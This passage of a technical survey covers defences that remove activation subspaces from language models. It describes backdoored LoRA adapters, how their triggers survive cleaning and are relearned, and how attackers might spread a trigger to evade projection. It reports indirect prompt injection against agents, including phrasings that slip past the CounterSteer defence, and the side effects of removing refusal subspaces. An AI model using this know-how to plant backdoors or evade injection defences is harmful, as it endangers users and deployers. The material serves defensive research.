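where β is a fixed scale. In the experiments below, B has eight columns, so everything the adapter adds at that point lies in a space of at most eight dimensions. An attacker can hide a backdoor in an adapter and share it. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, made such adapters by training on 1,000 ordinary instructions and 50 poisoned ones, then tried to clean them:

1. Run 12 clean instructions through the model, first alone and then with each of six suffixes, which gives 72 pairs.
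2. For each weight matrix that has an adapter, subtract the adapter's average output without the suffix from its average output with it.
3. Centre the 72 differences and compute their SVD.
4. Keep the first direction, u, and replace B with (I − uuᵀ)B.

The last step saves new adapter weights, so this method edits weights and is only a borderline case of removal at inference. It has the same effect as projecting u out of the adapter's output during inference, and it doesn't change what the original weights contribute along u.

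On the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, attack success fell from 60.4% to zero on 240 queries that used 20 suffixes, including the true trigger and variants of it. On 1,000 queries with new instructions, it fell from 70.3% to zero. The whole procedure took about five seconds on a laptop's graphics card. It also brought attack success to zero on larger Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters and on one of two models from other families.

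The suffixes do not have to include the trigger. Calibrating with polite phrases such as "thank you" worked just as well, because B stretches some directions more than others. Its second singular value was typically 0.67 times its first. If the suffixes cause equal variation along both corresponding input directions, the output has only 0.67², or 45%, as much variance along the second direction as along the first, so the SVD returns the first. The direction it returned had a median cosine similarity of 0.92 with the first singular vector of B.

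The method therefore mostly finds the adapter's strongest output direction, whatever that direction does. Fu and Gao applied the method to a harmless adapter that had taught the model to give short answers. The average answer grew from 56 characters to 119, compared with 141 for the model without the adapter. They advise screening adapters for signs of a backdoor before editing them.

Protecting the adapter's useful direction, as orthogonalising did for justified refusals, does not solve this. The NEEDLE method removes only the part of the trigger direction perpendicular to the main direction for clean inputs. These directions overlap heavily in an eight-dimensional space, where on average 55% of the trigger direction's squared length lay along the clean direction. When Fu and Gao tested NEEDLE, attacks still succeeded on 27.5% of the 240 queries.

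Editing only some layers can make an attack more likely to succeed. When the total size of the edit was the same for each group of layers, projecting the subspace out of only the first eight of 24 layers raised attack success from 60.4% to 70.8%, while projecting it out of only the last eight lowered attack success to 12.5%. Partial edits to the early or middle layers also made the model produce the attacker's output more often on clean requests.

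### How suppressed behaviour comes back

An attack success rate of zero shows that the trigger no longer works on the edited model. To see whether the backdoor was gone or only blocked, Fu and Gao merged each edited adapter into the model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. An epoch is one pass through those five. The training loss shows how badly the model predicts the attacker's answers during the first pass:

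| Starting point | Loss, first epoch | Attack success after 1 epoch (%) | After 2 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never poisoned | 2.270 | 0 | 100 |
| Poisoned adapter, one direction removed | 0.399 | 100 | 100 |
| Poisoned adapter, six directions removed from both A and B | 1.981 | 0 | 100 |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 harmless examples | 3.020 | 0 | 41.7 |

The model with one direction removed relearned the backdoor in one epoch, while the model that had never been poisoned showed no sign of it after the same training. Most of the mapping from trigger to answer must therefore have survived the edit, much as gender remained recoverable from edited word vectors. The differences that the trigger caused in the adapter's output still had 58% of their original length. When Fu and Gao removed further directions from both matrices in successive rounds, this figure fell to 12%, and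 attack success after one epoch fell from 100% to zero.

Five examples can plant the backdoor in a clean model within two epochs, so any traces left after removal save an attacker who can fine-tune the model only one epoch. Removing more directions cannot make the model more resistant than a clean one, because subtraction can at best restore the original model. Only harmless training made the model resist for longer. Fu and Gao partly reproduced this effect without further training by removing six directions and filling the vacated space with parts of a harmless adapter. This lowered attack success after two epochs to 25% on the 12 test prompts, and to 43% in a larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds.

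Removal at inference leaves even more of the backdoor in place than this weight edit, because the weights still contain all of it. Anyone who runs a copy of the model without the activation hook gets the backdoor back without any training. Fine-tuning the model for a harmless purpose might also change its activations enough that the old basis no longer fits them.

### Instructions hidden in documents

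An attacker can alter a model's input without being able to alter its training. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as programs that search the web or open emails. A web page or email may contain instructions for the agent to do something its user never asked for. This is called *indirect prompt injection*.

In *CounterSteer*, Mark Russinovich (2026) of Microsoft develops a defence for agents that run on open-weight models. The method starts from contrastive episodes in which the model either follows an embedded instruction or resists it. The mean difference between the two sets of activations gives a unit direction d at each layer. Before use, a candidate direction has to pass a causal test: subtracting it must make the model follow fewer injections, and adding it must make the model follow more, without stopping the model from acting at all. (On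 one of the five models, undefended attacks already succeeded every time, so adding the direction could not increase attack success.) One rejected candidate separated held-out attacks cleanly, but steering along it hardly changed attack success, which was 29.9% in one condition and 30.3% in the other.

Russinovich describes the defence as subtracting the direction, which makes it sound like projection removal. The formula shows otherwise. At a few layers, the software replaces each activation h with

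h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − cd) / ‖h − cd‖

where c is a constant for that layer. The amount subtracted is always c, however much of d the activation contains. CounterSteer is therefore additive steering with a negative sign, followed by a rescaling that restores the activation's original length. It uses a single mean difference and no SVD.

Let d = (1, 0) and c = 6. Subtracting cd from the activation (3, 4) gives (−3, 4), which already has the original length of 5, while projection removal would give (0, 4). An activation with no component along d, such as (0, 5), becomes (−6, 5) after subtraction and about (−3.8, 3.2) after rescaling. Projection removal would leave it unchanged.

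The software edits only the tokens of tool results, and only during prefill, when the model processes its input. It doesn't try to detect which of those tokens belong to an attack, so an attacker has no detector to fool. The main test used 180 episodes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and email while reading poisoned content. In a second test, an automated attacker rewrote each injection over up to six rounds, using feedback from the defended agent. The last column of the table compares the number of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack with the undefended model's total.

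| Model | Standard attacks: undefended (%) | Standard: CounterSteer (%) | Adaptive attacks: undefended (%) | Adaptive: CounterSteer (%) | Ordinary tasks completed (% of undefended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5 | 7.9 | 67.3 | 17.5 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9 | 7.2 | 73.0 | 18.8 | 94.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9 | 0.6 | not tested | not tested | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2 | 5.6 | not tested | not tested | 100 |
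| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 | 5.0 | 37.7 | 30.7 | 100 |

CounterSteer thus still fails against between 0.6% and 7.9% of standard attacks. On gpt-oss-20b, every attack that still succeeded was in a task where the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document. CounterSteer does not try to stop those attacks, because obeying the document is arguably what the user asked for. The adaptive attacker succeeded more than twice as often as the standard attacks against the two models at the top of the table. Most of that increase came from its starting texts, since rewriting them raised its success rate against gpt-oss-20b only from 14.7% to 17.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defence barely reduced the attacker's success rate. Russinovich considers the success rate without a defence too low on that model to compare defences, but the result gives no reason to rely on CounterSteer there.

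Keeping the direction secret would not help much. An attacker who repeated the published procedure on the public weights, with the same samples, recovered a direction whose cosine similarity to the real one was at least 0.974. Russinovich therefore gave an attacker the exact direction and strength, and gradients through the defended model. The attack succeeded in 2 of 52 episodes (3.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13%).

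This low figure partly reflects a weak attack. The same optimised texts succeeded in 22 of 52 episodes on the undefended model, fewer than the 26 for unoptimised injections. Knowing the direction did not immediately let this method bypass the defence, but a better optimiser might succeed.

The defence is weaker when the attacker wants to change a detail of a legitimate action, such as the recipient of an email, than when the attacker wants to trigger a new action. A search over 24 phrasings per case found a successful one in 13 of 18 cases, compared with 3 of 18 when the attacker wanted the agent to call a different tool. Some of the most effective phrasings were bland corrections that claimed no authority.

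Russinovich attributes this to how late the model decides. Probes on the injected text and other positions before the answer predicted the outcome barely better than chance, but probes on the tokens where the model wrote the altered detail scored 0.82 to 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). By then, the model had often repeated the injected sentence in its own reasoning, which CounterSteer does not edit. Also steering during generation did not help significantly.

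### Adversaries who adapt to a fixed subspace

An attacker might evade projection removal by finding text that produces the harmful behaviour while keeping Vᵀh near zero, because projection then barely changes the activation. CounterSteer adds a vector instead of projecting, so it would still shift such an activation by the full amount, but Russinovich did not test it against text optimised in this way.

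A fixed push has the opposite weakness, because it turns a long activation through a smaller angle than a short one. An attacker could therefore try to lengthen the activations of the injected text. In Russinovich's tests, attacks began to work again when the activations were 25% longer, but the most effective real text lengthened them by only about 1%. Lengthening would not help against a projection, which removes the same proportion of the component at any activation length.

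An attacker who controls the training data can also try to evade a fixed-rank projection by using more directions than the defender removes. This requires the shift in activations to vary from one input to another. If every trigger shifts activations by the same vector, the SVD will find that single direction, even if the vector changes all 4,096 numbers in an activation.

Suppose m equally common triggers each shift activations by the same distance, along m perpendicular directions. Each direction then accounts for 1/m of the squared differences, and removing r of them stops a fraction r/m of the attacks. Removing 18 directions stops all the attacks if m is 18, half of them if m is 36, and 18% if m is 100. The defender can remove more directions, but in the ResNet18 experiment, removing 100 reduced clean accuracy to 57%.

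When the pairs are poorly matched, a trigger signal spread over many directions can also be missing from the basis entirely. Suppose the triggers contribute 100 to the total of squared differences, and ordinary variation between pictures contributes 4 along each of 20 other directions. If the triggers share one direction, it comes first in the SVD. If they are spread evenly over 50 directions, each direction contributes only 2, so all 18 removed directions will represent ordinary content. The edit would then damage clean inputs and leave the backdoor intact. Matched pairs would prevent this failure.

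Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive adversary could spread a trigger's effect over more directions than the filter removes, and leave the problem to future work. The adapter experiments give some evidence on how hard this would be. When the trigger was a style of sentence instead of a fixed phrase, its effect spread over several directions, and removing one direction left the attack success rate at 54.2%. Removing six directions from both adapter matrices reduced it to zero.

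Other attempts to spread the signal failed. Fu and Gao trained one adapter with two triggers that led to very different outputs, a computer command and a sales message. The first direction still accounted for 81% of the squared differences after centring, and removing it stopped both attacks. They also simulated an attacker who tries to force the backdoor into other directions by occasionally deleting the leading one during training. With mild deletion, the backdoor still formed and removing one direction stopped it, while frequent deletion kept the model from learning the backdoor.

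The rank-one edit failed on only one model, Spark-X2.6-4B, where attack success over the 240 queries fell only from 17.5% to 16.2% and the exact trigger still worked every time. The backdoor was spread across all eight of the adapter's dimensions, and Fu and Gao had to scale the whole B matrix down to 30% before the trigger stopped working. They had poisoned this adapter with the standard recipe, without trying to spread the signal.

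## What happens to behaviours that were not targeted

Most experiments so far have checked for side effects with a few general benchmarks, such as exam questions or perplexity on Wikipedia text. These can detect overall damage to a model, but they give little information about whether removing one behaviour has changed a related one. The June 2026 experiment by Sharma and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured this directly. Their comparison of ranks in Gemma 2 gave only average side effects, but the full results show how removing each category's subspace affected every other category.

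They used six open-weight models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The most detailed figures cover the three smallest. There were three sets of test data:

- 500 requests written by GPT-4 and Gemini to provoke refusals, 100 in each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexually explicit (NSFW), deceptive or malicious, and against platform policy
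- jailbreak data, with eight categories of harmful request from existing safety benchmarks, such as violence and cybercrime
- statements that test *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, about geography, history, maths, science and matters of opinion.

The researchers removed each category's rank-2 subspace in full at one layer, then tested the model on held-out requests from every category. In the refusal tests, the prompt told the model to write REFUSE or COMPLY first, and the outcome was the margin

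μ = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY)

Lowering the margin by 2 makes COMPLY e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to REFUSE.

However, a change in the margin may not change the model's answer. If the margin falls from 10 to 3, REFUSE is still about 20 times as likely as COMPLY, but a fall from 1 to −1 makes COMPLY more likely. The tables give changes in the margin without the starting values, so they don't show how many answers changed. Even a model that writes COMPLY could then give a vague or useless answer.

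### Removing one category shifts the others

Removing a category's subspace changed that category's margin by an average absolute value of 4.06 in Llama 3 8B, 5.03 in Gemma 2 and 3.11 in Mistral 7B over the last 12 layers. The other four categories changed by an average of 3.71, 4.73 and 2.99, or 91% to 96% as much. Choosing a different layer would not have helped, because at six depths in each model the average effect on the other categories was 81% to 110% of the effect on the targeted one.

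This table shows the changes in Gemma 2's margin at the eighth layer from the output. Negative numbers mean the model shifted toward complying.

| Subspace removed | Harmful | Copyright | Deceptive | NSFW | Against policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Copyright | +2.85 | +3.84 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.44 |
| Deceptive | −6.99 | −7.25 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.86 |
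| NSFW | +1.31 | +0.31 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.70 |
| Against policy | −6.71 | −8.73 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.17 |

The effects on other categories are asymmetric. Removing the against-policy subspace lowered the margin for harmful requests by 6.71, dividing the odds of refusal by about 820, whereas removing the harmful subspace lowered the margin for against-policy requests by only 0.21. Sharma and colleagues conclude that some categories are "upstream control points" with broad effects, while others are more isolated. Removing the copyright or NSFW subspace made Gemma more likely to refuse every kind of request. They suggest that these subspaces help the model distinguish borderline requests from forbidden ones, and that without them it becomes more cautious by default.

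The numbers differ far more between rows than within them, so the effect depends mostly on which subspace is removed and hardly on the topic of the request. A simpler explanation may be that all the test prompts have roughly the same component in a given subspace, perhaps because they share a template, so removing it shifts them all by roughly the same amount. Suppose three requests have components of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 along some direction, and each unit adds 1.5 to the margin. Removing the direction lowers the margins by 7.35, 7.5 and 7.65, even though the direction barely distinguishes the requests. Replacing the component with its average of 5, as Marshall and colleagues do, would change each margin by at most 0.15.

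Sharma and colleagues used plain projection, so their results can't separate the effect of losing a common offset from the effect of losing information about a category. In Mistral 7B too, removing any one subspace affected all categories of request about equally. Llama 3's results were less uniform, because copyright requests were affected less than the others whichever subspace was removed.

The five categories are also all topics within one behaviour, refusal, so the results are good evidence that removing refusals on one topic will affect refusals on others. The sycophancy results are similar. Removing Gemma's geography subspace raised its margin for agreeing by 1.29 on geography and by 2.31 on matters of opinion. But the researchers analysed refusal and sycophancy separately, so their results don't show that an edit to refusal makes a model more sycophantic.

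### How much two subspaces share

To find out whether geometry could predict these side effects, Sharma and colleagues measured the *principal angles* between subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If A and B are the two bases, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of AᵀB. For two rank-2 subspaces, the overlap score is the mean squared cosine:

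overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂) / 2

The score is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose A is spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and B by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.866). They share their first direction, and their second directions are 60 degrees apart, so the score is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

Any two refusal categories could score highly just because both sets of pairs contrast refusing with complying. If they had that one direction in common and nothing else, the angles would be 0 and 90 degrees and the overlap 0.5. To measure what the categories share beyond this, the researchers first removed a *decision subspace*:

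1. They pooled the differences from all categories and computed the principal components.
2. They ranked the components by how strongly the differences' scores along them correlated with the margin.
3. They projected the two highest-ranked components out of the differences.
4. They computed a new rank-2 subspace for each category and measured the overlap between those.

This step changed the average overlap most in Llama 3 8B, where it fell from 0.83 to 0.67 over the last 12 layers. The overlap rose slightly in Gemma 2, from 0.25 to 0.27, and in Mistral 7B, from 0.30 to 0.33. The paper's claim that the shared decision makes categories look more similar than they are fits the averages for Llama but not those for Gemma 2 or Mistral 7B.

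The removal experiments used the original subspaces, which still contained the decision directions, so the overlap scores are for somewhat different subspaces from the ones removed.

### Predicting side effects from geometry

Overlap alone was a poor predictor of the size of the collateral effect. The correlation was 0.43 in Llama 3 8B, 0.16 in Gemma 2 and 0.21 in Mistral 7B, so overlap accounted for about 18%, 3% and 5% of the variation. In the larger models, the correlation was about 0.35 for Llama and 0.21 for Gemma, while Mistral Small showed a different pattern. Overlap also can't explain why the effect between two behaviours depends on which subspace is removed, because it is the same in both directions. In Gemma 2, the deceptive and NSFW subspaces had the highest overlap of any pair, at 0.69. Removing the deceptive subspace lowered the margin for NSFW requests by 7.55, but removing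 the NSFW subspace raised the margin for deceptive requests by 1.03.

The correlation also depends on the size of the decision subspace. In Llama 3 8B, it was 0.54 after removing one decision direction, 0.43 after two, 0.32 after three and 0.02 after four. The researchers chose two partly because that setting gave a strong correlation, so the reported correlation is probably somewhat too high.

The second predictor is the angle between a category's subspace and the decision subspace. Across all layers, strong effects occurred mainly where overlap was high and this angle was small. The sycophancy results for Llama 3 8B fit this pattern well. Science and maths were within 12 degrees of the decision subspace, and removing them shifted the other categories by 6.1 and 6.5 on average. Opinion was 32 degrees away, and removing it shifted the others by only 1.5.

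The refusal results fit less well. The next table gives the first principal angle for each category and the average change in the other four, calculated from the published results for the eighth layer from the output:

| Subspace removed | Gemma 2: angle | Gemma 2: change in others | Mistral 7B: angle | Mistral 7B: change in others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 57° | 0.3 | 73° | 0.2 |
| Copyright | 37° | 3.2 | 72° | 1.5 |
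| Deceptive | 75° | 7.4 | 35° | 0.5 |
| NSFW | 80° | 0.8 | 56° | 16.8 |
| Against policy | 49° | 7.8 | 65° | 15.2 |

In Mistral 7B, the category closest to the decision subspace had one of the weakest effects. In Gemma 2, deceptive requests were nearly perpendicular to the decision subspace but had one of the strongest effects. In the jailbreak data, Gemma's subspace for non-violent crimes was 10 degrees from the decision subspace, yet removing it changed every other category's margin by less than 1. An appendix reports that larger angles went with stronger effects in several of the larger models, the opposite of the paper's main conclusion.

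A subspace's closeness to the decision adds some information, but not enough for a developer to conclude that an edit is safe. One reason may be that an angle doesn't measure how much of an activation at inference lies inside the subspace.

Sharma and colleagues also removed only the "private" part of the deceptive subspace, which excludes directions shared with the NSFW subspace. In Llama 3 8B, this reduced the effect on the target category from 2.20 to 0.29, but the largest effect on another category was larger, at 0.41. Protecting one known direction by orthogonalisation, as the edit for false refusals does, can therefore reduce side effects without making the edit selective.

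### Is there a separate subspace for safety?

A stronger claim is that safety has no subspace of its own. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. Most of their experiments concern weights. They computed an SVD of the weight changes produced by alignment or safety training and kept the leading directions as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful exchanges and measured how much of each new weight change lay in that subspace.

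The subspace contained about the same share of the maths update as of the harmful update. Keeping only the part of the maths update inside the subspace improved maths scores more than keeping a random part of the same size. Doing the same with the harmful update also raised harmfulness more than the random control did, though the gap could be small. In Llama 3.2 1B, keeping the leading three-quarters of the directions gave a harmfulness score of 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions make training more effective, whatever its purpose.

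A second experiment removed the candidate subspace from the weight change produced by fine-tuning on a mixture with 20% harmful data. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together. Removing the leading directions reduced maths ability more than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate in both cases.

They also compared the leading directions of different weight changes, using a version of the same overlap score. The changes from harmful training and safety training were never the most similar pair. In their one experiment on activations, harmful and helpful prompts produced activations in overlapping regions. They conclude that projection is unlikely to suppress harm without a comparable loss of usefulness.

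Failing to find a safety subspace in weight changes doesn't rule out finding a useful one by contrasting activations, because weight changes show what training altered, while a contrastive subspace captures what differs between two sets of activations. The failure can therefore be consistent with some of the removals described earlier, even though they seem to conflict with it. CARE, for instance, made several kinds of attack much less successful while slightly reducing accuracy on harmless image questions.

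Two sets of activations can overlap completely in their leading directions and still differ along another direction. Suppose activations from harmful and harmless prompts vary in the same way along 20 axes, but the harmful ones are shifted by a small constant along another axis. If the 20 axes carry most of the variance, the two sets will have the same leading directions and an overlap of 1, but their means will differ only along the other axis.

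A removal can be useful even if it affects more than safety, as long as its other effects are small enough. So the evidence from Ponkshe and colleagues doesn't refute the successful removals, but it is a reason to doubt that any of them found directions used only for harm. The same doubt applies to methods that constrain an edit to leave benign inputs alone.

### Directions that many tasks share

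An edit could harm unrelated tasks if its subspace includes directions that the model uses to answer all kinds of questions. On this point, Huang cites Shao and colleagues, who recorded activations while the model generated text on many tasks, ran PCA on the pooled data, and kept the components that accounted for at least 0.1% of the retained variance in every task.

In one experiment, removing 48 such directions at layer 10, during generation only, lowered accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks by 19.5 points on average. The edited model scored close to chance on most of them, with 23.1% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and 13.7% on QASC, which has eight. Removing 48 directions estimated from prompts, or 48 random ones, raised average accuracy by 0.2 or 0.3 points.

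Another experiment split a 32-direction shared subspace in Llama 2 7B into two parts. Removing the 3 directions most closely tied to reading out words did not lower accuracy, while removing the other 29 lowered it by 16.8 points. Probes could read digits, equation symbols and markers of reasoning steps from the 29 directions much better than from the 3.

Shao and colleagues then restored the removed component. At layer 10 of Llama 2 7B, removal had changed 449 answers, and restoring the component at only the first step of generation recovered 385 of them. On a set of algebra questions, a component taken from a different question worked about as well as the original. This suggests that much of the damage came from losing a nearly constant offset rather than information specific to each question. Restoring an average value might prevent much of that damage, and a similar offset could explain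 the uniform rows in Gemma's table.

Directions computed for a narrow purpose can overlap with the shared subspace. Shao and colleagues tested three additive steering vectors, which pushed answers towards one side of yes/no, true/false or good/bad, and found that about 15% to 16% of each vector's squared length lay in the shared subspace. A developer could check a removal basis the same way before using it. But Huang cautions that the effect of deleting a whole subspace may not predict the effect of moving a short distance within it.

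### Setting a limit on the damage

Since some loss may be unavoidable, a developer can decide in advance how much to accept. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this approach with additive steering on four models and seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination:

1. Choose a layer using validation data for the target behaviour alone.
2. Try several steering strengths at that layer, measuring accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.
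3. For each strength and benchmark, find the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. Reject the strength if any of these falls below the permitted loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
4. Of the remaining strengths, pick the one with the largest effect on the behaviour, fix it, and test it on new data.

A setting passed the final test if its effect on the behaviour was reliably above zero and all three benchmarks stayed within the capability limit. Of the settings that applied any steering, 37.5% passed with a limit of 1 point, 72.7% with 3 points and 76.8% with 5. The behavioural effects carried over well to new data (rank correlation 0.945), so most failures probably came from exceeding the capability limit.

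The pass rate at 1 point may be low because the test is too small, not because most of those settings did real damage. Suppose an edit changes the outcome on 4% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. Average accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval extends about 1 point either way, which puts the edit right at the limit. Testing against a 1-point limit therefore requires more questions.

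Raj found that settings within the budget could still damage abilities outside the three benchmarks, and that their effects didn't always carry over to free-form answers. Raj also measured how steering one behaviour affected another. The similarity between two behaviours' directions predicted these effects only modestly, much as in the Oxford results, although Raj tested more varied behaviours. The same procedure would work for removal, with the rank and the strength α in place of the steering strength.

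### What a collateral test should include

A good test should cover behaviours near the target as well as unrelated ones. Someone who removes refusals on one topic should measure refusals on other topics, along with behaviours such as sycophancy and multi-step arithmetic. Each possible edit needs its own test, because the effect of removing behaviour A on behaviour B is weak evidence of the effect of removing B on A.

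The test should also include answers generated under the same conditions as in deployment. Margins help detect small shifts, but they can't show whether the answers got worse. Shao and colleagues ranked 260 steering vectors and feature directions. Rankings based on processing the prompt had correlations of −0.37 to 0.17 with the vectors' usefulness during generation, depending on the type of vector. Rankings based on generation had correlations of 0.59 to 0.77.

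An edit can spoil many correct answers without lowering average accuracy, so Huang proposes reporting a repair rate (the share of wrong answers that become right) and a harm rate (the share of right answers that become wrong). Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. One edit corrects 10 answers and spoils 10, while another corrects 100 and spoils 100. Both leave accuracy at 60%, but the harm rate is 1.7% for the first and 16.7% for the second.

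The usual control removes random directions, matched for the amount removed. Another useful control restores the average component after removal, which shows how much of the damage comes from a missing offset. The developer should decide how much loss is acceptable for each behaviour before choosing the rank, layer and strength, and should hold out some data and at least one benchmark from that choice. Overlap scores are too unreliable to replace any of these tests, but they take little compute and can suggest which behaviours to test first.

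## What removal costs in safety uses and in reliability uses

Whether a loss of quality is acceptable depends on what the edit gains and how often the gain occurs. The table compares the main cases. "Not measured" means the paper did not test something, and a dash means the paper may or may not have tested it.

| Case | Calibration data | Tuning | Extra running time | Loss of quality | Collateral effects | Adversary |
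|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in word vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues | 10 word pairs | List of words that keep their gender | None | Up to 0.4 points on three tests | — | None expected |
| Invented objects, Dastmalchi and colleagues | 5,000 captioned pictures, 25,000 altered copies | Rank, layers, noise level | None visible | Up to 0.25 BLEU below beam search | Model still names real objects | None expected |
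| Invented objects, Cheraghian and colleagues | True and false captions | Clusters, rank | At least one extra pass; time not measured | Up to 0.1 BLEU below greedy decoding | — | None expected |
| Toxic text, Singh and colleagues | 2,000 toxic prompts, no pairs | Rank, strength | About 3% | Perplexity up 15–36% on the larger models | Under half a point on seven benchmarks; refusals not measured | — |
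| Harmful answers, Belo and colleagues | 4,000 requests with two answers each | Number of directions | About 3% | Perplexity of safe answers from unchanged to far higher | Everyday questions not measured | — |
| Needless refusals, Wang, Hu and colleagues | 384 requests, unpaired | Layer, overlap λ | — | 0.2–0.8 points on MMLU | More harmful requests answered in 6 of 10 comparisons | — |
| Hidden triggers, Chatterjee and colleagues | Images with the attack's own triggers | Rank, strength | 0.03–0.07 ms per call | 1.24 points of accuracy | — | Adaptive attack not measured |
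| Poisoned adapter, Fu and Gao (weight edit) | 72 pairs from 12 instructions | Rank, layers | None | — | Undoes much of what a harmless adapter taught | Several adaptive attacks tested |
| Injected instructions, Russinovich (adds a vector) | Episodes of obeying and resisting | Layers, strength | — | 0–7% fewer ordinary tasks completed | — | Adaptive attacks succeed 18–31% of the time |
| Refusals by topic, Sharma and colleagues | 60 pairs per topic | Rank | — | — | 91–96% of the intended effect | — |

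The quality column mixes BLEU, perplexity and exam accuracy, so it can't be used to rank the edits. It gives little reason to think that safety edits always damage a model more per request than reliability edits do. The two uses differ more in how often requests trigger the behavior the edit is meant to correct.

### The arithmetic of one edit

Removing a subspace of 8 directions from the 4,096-number activations of Llama 2 7B adds about 0.03% to a layer's computation. For each token, computing the coefficients Vᵀh takes 8 × 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or 65,536 operations. Multiplying V by the coefficients takes about another 65,536, and subtracting the result from h takes 4,096, for a total of about 135,000. The layer itself takes about 400 million operations per token, because it has about 200 million weights and each one needs a multiplication and an addition.

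V contains 32,768 numbers, which take up 64 KiB at 16 bits each. Bases for 17 layers take up about 1.1 MiB, roughly as much as the same model's key-value cache for two tokens. The software should store V rather than the full matrix VVᵀ, which would take up 32 MiB per layer and raise the extra computation to 8% of the layer's. Chatterjee and colleagues also store only V. Their bases take up 0.12 to 2.25 MB, compared with 94 to 338 MB for the networks.

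The added computation grows in proportion to the number of directions removed. Removing 64 directions adds 0.26% to a layer's computation, and removing 1,024 adds about 4%.

An instruction in the prompt can add more computation than editing activations. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) finds that setting the component along one direction to a chosen value adds about 0.0001% to the operation count of Llama 2 7B. A 100-token instruction in front of a 20-token question accounts for 84% of the computation for reading the prompt and 0.4% of the computation for generating each token. The 84% is high because the question is so short. In front of a 2,000-token document, the same instruction would account for about 5%.

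### What the arithmetic leaves out

Measured overheads range from negligible to about 50% more running time. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) reports about 10 milliseconds per token for an unedited model on an H100, a fast data-centre graphics card, and about 15 with activation steering. The difference grew when the card handled 16 requests at once. However, *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) found that fixed vectors added a negligible delay to two Gemma 2 models on an older A100. Both papers tested small additions to the activations, so their results probably differ because of the software and hardware rather than the arithmetic.

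One likely source of delay is the way a processor hands work to a graphics card. Generating a token involves many short programs, called kernels, and launching them one at a time can take a noticeable share of the total time. *Foundry* (2026) explains that serving software therefore records the whole sequence as a "CUDA graph" and launches it in one go. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that this saved 3.05 milliseconds per token, or 20.6%, for Qwen2.5 7B on an H100 handling one request. On the slower L4 card, it made generation only about 3% faster.

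A server would lose those savings if an activation hook forced it to turn graphs off, but that may not be necessary. A graph replays the operations it recorded, which can include a fixed projection. Python code that decides whether to edit each request does not run again during the replay, so a developer would have to express that decision as an operation on the GPU, for example by multiplying the edit by a strength α that is zero for some requests.

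Slow research code can also make an overhead look small. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B produced 24 tokens a second in Hugging Face's standard library with one request at a time, 654 with batches of 32, and 13,393 in vLLM, a program built for serving. An extra 5 milliseconds per token is a 12% delay when each token takes 41 milliseconds, but a 50% delay when each takes 10. The image-description edit of Dastmalchi and colleagues ran at 0.70 pictures a second with and without the projection. Rounding to two decimal places could hide a slowdown of about 1%, and the percentage might be larger on a faster server.

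Servers also process many people's requests together. With continuous batching, which *Mind the Delay* (2026) describes, new requests can join the batch each time the model generates a token, so the batch may contain both prompts and half-finished answers. If every request uses the same basis, the server can run one projection and vary only α. If 64 requests each need their own basis, the card has to read 4 MiB of bases per layer instead of 64 KiB. That is only 1% of the size of the layer's weights, but the server needs special code to match each token with its basis. Requests with different edits also can't share cached keys and values for a common opening, because editing the prompt's activations changes the keys and values in later layers.

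Large models require extra engineering because they run across several GPUs. According to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), open-source steering libraries do not yet support large deployments that split each layer between GPUs. Editing the weights avoids most of these problems, but the edit then applies equally to every request.

Methods that adapt to the input may need extra passes through the model. Cheraghian and colleagues describe their overhead as negligible apart from one additional pass on the masked picture. Suppose the picture and prompt come to 600 tokens and the description to 64. The additional pass raises the number of tokens processed from 664 to 1,264, which nearly doubles the operations. The waiting time increases by a smaller proportion because the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. Their formula also edits the prompt's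 activations, but the weights for that edit are known only after both passes finish. An implementation that follows the formula would therefore have to run part of the original prompt again.

### Calibrating again

A basis is specific to one set of weights, so a developer who fine-tunes the model or moves to a new version can reuse the pairs but has to recompute the activations. Dastmalchi and colleagues' method needs 30,000 passes for a new basis, one for each of the 5,000 original pictures and 25,000 altered ones. Choosing the settings takes longer than the SVD. At 0.70 pictures a second, describing 500 test pictures takes about 12 minutes, so a search over 16 combinations of rank, layers and noise takes a little over three hours on one GPU, or over nine if each combination gets three runs.

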